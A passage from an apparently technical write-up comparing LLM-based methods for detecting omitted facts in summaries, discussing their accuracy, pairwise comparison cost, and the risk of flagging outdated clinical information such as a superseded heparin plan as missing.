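| Direct prompting | Gives one LLM all the texts and has it list covered and missing facts | 88% |

AI judges did poorly on clinical notes but improved when they checked facts one by one. Direct prompting may have succeeded for a similar reason, since Dejl and colleagues' prompt requires a list of facts rather than a single score. Their task was probably easier too. The sources were Wikipedia passages that contradicted each other, and an incomplete answer typically gave only one side.

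Direct prompting has drawbacks for long records. In another test with longer sources, it sometimes failed to match facts that the source and the answer worded differently. Its accuracy also varied more with the choice of LLM than that of question answering. The entailment method would be even less practical, because it compares statements in pairs. For m statements in the summary and n relevant ones in the source, the number of comparisons is:

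2mn + n(n − 1)

With 20 statements in the summary and 580 in the record, that comes to about 359,000.

All three methods estimate a fact's importance by its relevance to a user's question. A hospital summary has no such question, so an evaluator would have to write one, and a broad one such as "What happened during this stay?" would exclude very few facts as unimportant.

Dejl and colleagues also warn that their methods treat every source as reliable. A summary that correctly leaves out yesterday's heparin plan could therefore lose points for an omission. OmitEHR could make the same mistake, because its coverage check tests only whether a sentence is in the summary, not whether it is still true. A doctor who added the flagged sentence without checking the current orders would put an outdated instruction back into the record.
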